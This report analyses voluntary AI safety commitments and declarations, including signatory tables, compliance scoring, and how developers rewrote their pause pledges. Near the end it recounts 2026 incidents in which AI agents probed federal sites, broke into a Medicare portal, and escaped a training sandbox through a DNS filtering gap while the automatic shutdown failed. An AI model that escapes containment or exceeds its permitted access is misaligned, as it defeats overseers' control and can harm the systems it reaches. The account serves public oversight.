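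The full document gives more detail under each heading and adds "practical implications", according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. It says people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security, and that children and vulnerable adults need special protection from manipulation. It also warns that building data centres without involving local communities may be politically unsustainable. A campaigner could check whether a company respects the right of appeal, but that right concerns how hospitals and courts use AI and would not help anyone decide whether a new frontier model is fit for release.

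Sources describe the companies' role in the Dumfries House Principles on AI differently. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories". The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) more carefully uses "participants" for people from those companies and Amazon who contributed to the principles. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that the company "welcomes" them, but a company can help draft principles and welcome them without promising to follow them.

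LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles are binding, but Ditchley's statement that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" leaves little doubt that they are not. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as values and limits that companies and governments can use to judge their own choices. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind liked that the initiative "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values and people's relationship with technology. Those questions deserve attention, but they are much easier for competing companies to discuss together than a rule on who may block a model.

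Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads an association for safe and ethical AI, welcomed the principles but was not satisfied with them. He said that companies could not keep acting as if they alone decided what happens, and that governments should listen to the developers' own warnings about existential risk. The King spoke of robust debate and some disagreement, and said the principles could never be the final word.

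### Who signed what

The table covers the main frontier developers and the governments whose positions differ most. Its entries for the Paris Call follow the Dutch list. "Took part" in the last column means Ditchley named the company among the contributors or a leader attended the reception.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call | Call for Control | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
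| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Governments only | Took part |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Governments only | Took part |
| Google | Signed | No | Governments only | Took part |
| Nvidia | Signed | No | Governments only | Took part |
| Meta | Signed | No | Governments only | Not named |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Signed | No | Governments only | Not named |
| Microsoft | No | Signed | Governments only | Took part |
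| Amazon | No | No | Governments only | Took part |
| Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face | No | Signed | Governments only | Not named |
| United States | Signed by President Trump | No | No | Not named |
| Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway, Bahrain | Not a party | Signed | Signed | Not named |
| France | Not a party | Signed | Not at first; on later lists | Not named |
| Britain | Not a party | Signed | No | Prime minister attended |
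| Japan, Sierra Leone | Not a party | Signed | Not among the original signatories | Not named |
| Germany, Australia, Singapore | Not a party | No | Signed | Not named |
| European Commission | Not a party | No | Signed | Not named |
| China | Not a party | No | No | Not named |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts open to them and took part in the third. Both have asked for binding law, but they also have the most to explain after the break-ins of 2026, so their signatures could reflect conviction, a need to repair their reputations, or both. Meta and xAI signed only the accord.

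### Whether vague texts help

The better argument for such declarations is the work officials do afterwards. The Bletchley summit commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chairs, and governments later linked their AI safety institutes in a network. The Paris Call relies on that network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to make test results easier to compare. A tester in Canada who finds a dangerous skill in a model needs to know whom to call in Japan, and people who meet regularly can know that without a treaty.

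Voluntary promises can also become law. Companies had promised to publish safety frameworks before California required large developers to do so. Legislators found it easier to demand something the companies already did and had called reasonable. The Paris Call's shutdown mechanisms could also become legal requirements, because a company that has said it will build them would struggle to convince a parliament that they are impossible. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the 2027 G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), and could try to turn such promises into binding rules there.

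Thesis9 makes a related case for the Dumfries House Principles, which is that journalists and regulators can quote them when a company that welcomed them removes every route to a human appeal. This only works if the wording is specific enough that a company could clearly violate it, and "prudence is common sense" is too vague for that.

Critics reply that declarations let governments appear active. A minister who has just appeared with ten chief executives has less reason to spend months on a bill they dislike, and the companies can tell legislators to wait to see how the new commitments work. Britain fits this account well. It hosted the first summit in 2023, promised binding rules in 2024 and still had no bill when it signed the Paris Call in 2026. But other explanations are at least as plausible, including the wish to attract AI investment and to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

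The delay is hard to see elsewhere. The EU completed its AI Act after Bletchley, and California and New York passed their laws while the summits continued. Demand for law also continued. LaCasse reports that on the day of the Buckingham Palace reception, Bill Gates published an open letter asking Congress for immediate legislation and a separate AI regulator.

The risk of delay is probably greatest where a declaration addresses the same subject as a pending bill in weaker terms. A legislator who wants mandatory independent testing may hear that the main developers have already agreed to it, and will have to point out that the declaration commits them to testing only "as appropriate".

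## Whether the voluntary commitments have been kept

AI companies have made formal safety promises to governments since July 2023. They have mostly kept the promises to publish something, but have done worse on those that gave outsiders access or could delay a model. The four leading American developers have also weakened their most demanding promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

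On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies followed in September, including Nvidia and IBM, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what they promised:

1. Attack their own models to find dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, using outside testers as well as staff. The industry calls this red-teaming.
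2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on what their models can do and where they fail.
7. Research the risks to society and empower the teams that deal with them.
8. Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

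The companies were to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments. However, the July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. A company could release a weaker model without taking any of the promised steps.

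The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed at first, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. According to Longterm Wiki, they agreed to set thresholds for "intolerable" risks and not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records three outcomes the companies were to achieve, the most concrete of which was a published safety framework. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

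### Sixteen companies and 30 indicators

Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed check of the 2023 commitments. They divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own published material showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The team used material available by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports.

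The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent and Nvidia 50 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13 percent.

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports its model's capabilities | 16 |
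| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Its forum shares information about risks | 7 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Its red-teaming covers all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| It empowers its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

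Companies were best at keeping promises that matched their commercial interests. Every company described what its model could do, since customers want to know. All 16 also belonged to a forum for sharing information, but fewer than half could show that members of their forum used it to share anything about risks.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent, and 11 of them scored zero. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 percent, which is too high to fit its statement that no company got full marks. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92 percent, partly because half of them built no models that produce sound or images and so got those points automatically.

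The scores depend on what companies chose to publish. Only the sixth commitment required them to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep security details secret, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. The scoring can also be lenient. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

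The researchers also had to use a good deal of judgement. The two scorers agreed on 76 percent of the points before discussion, compared with about half if they had awarded points at random at the average rate. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as the one to "advance privacy".

MIT Technology Review had earlier found similar results. A year after the first signing, it asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. It found progress on red-teaming and marking content, but less on sharing information and public reporting.

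Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, listing what they did to fulfill each part. Five of the six signatories of the White House Accord had also signed the 2023 commitments. The accord still doesn't require signatories to publish what their auditors find.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The list of signatories in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) grew to 20 on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by March 2025.

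| When the company published a framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver |
| February 2025, around the deadline | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia |
| Not by March 2025 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai, 01.AI, MiniMax |

xAI is a doubtful case. Its draft applied to future models, and the company promised a final version within three months but published it only in August. Mistral and Z.ai still had no full framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

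Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) reviewed its own progress and wrote that it "remains committed" to its promises from Bletchley and Seoul. It cited the framework it had published in December 2023, which met the main Seoul requirement five months before OpenAI made the promise.

### Releases without the promised documents or tests

In 2025 three leading developers released models without a safety report:

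- **Google** released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first report on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it stood by them.
- **OpenAI** released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. It said the model was not at the frontier and didn't need one.
- **xAI** released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report on its safety in August. The company had signed the Seoul commitments but not those of 2023.

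OpenAI's answer was consistent with the narrow scope of the 2023 text. Google's delay is harder to defend, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was its most capable model at the time. Customers could use it for weeks before outsiders could read how Google had tested it.

Some developers were also slow to give outside testers the access they had promised. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) test models before release. By late April 2024 three had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access later improved, and the institute tested several Claude models before launch, though sometimes for only a few days.

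### The grades of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the best-known regular assessment of the companies' safety practices. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented the December 2025 edition, in which five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time. The July 2026 edition covered nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts read the evidence and gave grades, which the institute averaged.

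eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For their safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-.

These grades reflect the panel's values more than Wang's points do, because each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence. The panel included the head of Encode, the advocacy group that criticised Anthropic's leaked bill. A panel of industry lawyers would probably have graded more generously. But the institute's factual findings about the frameworks do not depend on the grades, and anyone can check those findings against the published texts.

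The institute found that frameworks had become more complete but often lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The four companies had also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models.

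Neither the index nor Wang's study can show what happens inside a company. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. Two weeks later an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal. As the index reported, OpenAI had a broad set of tests and worked with many outside testers, but neither revealed that its training environments were leaking.

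### How companies rewrote their frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the first three safety frameworks all provided for halting development and deployment if the developer could not manage the risks. It also found that the policies allowed for updates as developers learned more.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy made any such delay depend partly on whether Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while rivals continued. The new version also strengthened disclosure by adding regular risk reports and outside review.

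Kaplan's reasoning is sound if a rival with weaker safeguards would otherwise take the lead, and it supports Amodei's case for a law that binds every developer.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm, but it judges for itself whether it has met these conditions. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to overrule the group.

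OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. Most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Financial Times had just reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

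Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use, and Meta added detail on how it identifies risks. Both changes made the companies' commitments stricter, but both companies also weakened their pledges to pause. A pledge to pause restricts a company far more than an extra chapter on manipulation, so simply counting the stricter and looser changes would be misleading.

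### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI restricted or halted work on its most capable models several times in 2026. The first pause that summer involved a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

The Hugging Face breach led to a larger slowdown. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let some of the work resume under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model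 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI had another reason to slow down besides the breach. On 7 August it had decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. The framework requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company has no plans to release it, so slowing down was consistent with a written promise. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, which the company had never given to a model before. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

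OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new safeguards added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity. If the system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

That arrangement failed a month later, on 20 September. An agent in training, which was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of addresses. It used the gap to contact a public chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and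 a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and most tool use for its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. OpenAI kept ChatGPT and its other public services running. It also abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more work on alignment.

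OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause ended on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that the company had resumed training its most advanced models and barred internet access. OpenAI says a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This system would have made a large difference on 20 September if someone had given that order.

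Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented misbehaviour that might require such a pause. But after its own incidents, it moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

### Safety cases

OpenAI also began to write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used them. A safety case requires more than an ordinary report of safety test results, because the developer also has to explain why the results are enough and what assumptions its conclusion depends on.

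The September escape shows how this can help. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that the monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and the monitors detected it. Their alert was of little use until someone stopped the run, so a good safety case would also have needed evidence that the automatic shutdown worked.

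On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of those for aircraft or reactors would be hard. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

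OpenAI writes and approves its own safety arguments, so outsiders cannot tell how weak an argument must be for the company to reject it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that governments could use safety cases to check whether a developer complies with future regulation. A regulator could then challenge the developer's assumptions before training starts.

### Whether the promises changed anything

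A company can keep a commitment by doing what it would have done anyway. In Wang's study, the seven original signatories scored 69 percent on average, while the eight that joined in September 2023 scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, or know what each company did before signing.

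The best evidence that a promise changed behaviour comes from the Seoul deadline. Six companies published frameworks in the month of the deadline, several of them within days of the summit, and that timing is hard to explain otherwise. But it shows only that the promise led them to publish a document by a certain date, and some of the frameworks may describe what the companies were already doing.

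OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain. The company's framework required safeguards for Astra, but the company also faced a Senate investigation and public embarrassment over the Hugging Face breach, and any of these could have been enough to prompt the pauses. Anthropic's conduct suggests that promises and behaviour are only loosely connected, because in February it withdrew its pledge to pause, and in November it postponed its next training run.

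### What binding duties have changed so far

The law has had some effect on what companies disclose. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code (OpenAI, 2026). The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

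These documents may not reflect safer practice. OpenAI wrote that its older voluntary framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond the law. The new document covers released models, but covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight.

The clearest advantage of binding duties is that regulators can ask for more, as the European Commission did with OpenAI and Anthropic after the break-ins. Nobody could do this under the 2023 commitments or the Seoul text. But the Commission had not issued any fines by early December, and California's attorney general appeared not to have brought a case under SB 53. It is too early to say whether the threat of penalties makes companies behave more safely.

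Law may discourage strong promises. SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so a company that promises to stop training at a precise threshold takes a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge two months after the act took effect, although it gave competition as the reason. A legislature could remove the incentive to be vague by setting the minimum content of frameworks in law.

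### The case for voluntary commitments

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point out that they came much sooner than law. Seven companies agreed to red-teaming and public reporting in July 2023, while the European Commission could not enforce its rules for AI models until August 2026. In those three years, even partly kept commitments gave outsiders more information than they would otherwise have had. Wang and colleagues criticise the commitments as vague, but they also see advantages in letting companies experiment with methods and apply the same ones in countries with different laws.

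Another advantage of voluntary commitments is that developers can adjust them quickly. OpenAI changed its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, and extended it again when Astra appeared more dangerous than expected. A regulator would probably have needed months to write the same requirements.

Voluntary commitments can also prepare the way for law, as the companies' safety frameworks did in California. If legislators had started in 2023, they would have had no working examples to copy and might have enacted definitions and tests that developers abandoned a year later.

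These arguments are strongest for methods that are still changing, such as how to monitor an agent. They are weaker for simple duties that need no further experiment, such as publishing a safety report on the day of release. Google and xAI still failed to do this in 2025. Because companies can adjust their commitments, they have also been able to loosen them under competitive pressure. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the state cannot block the change.
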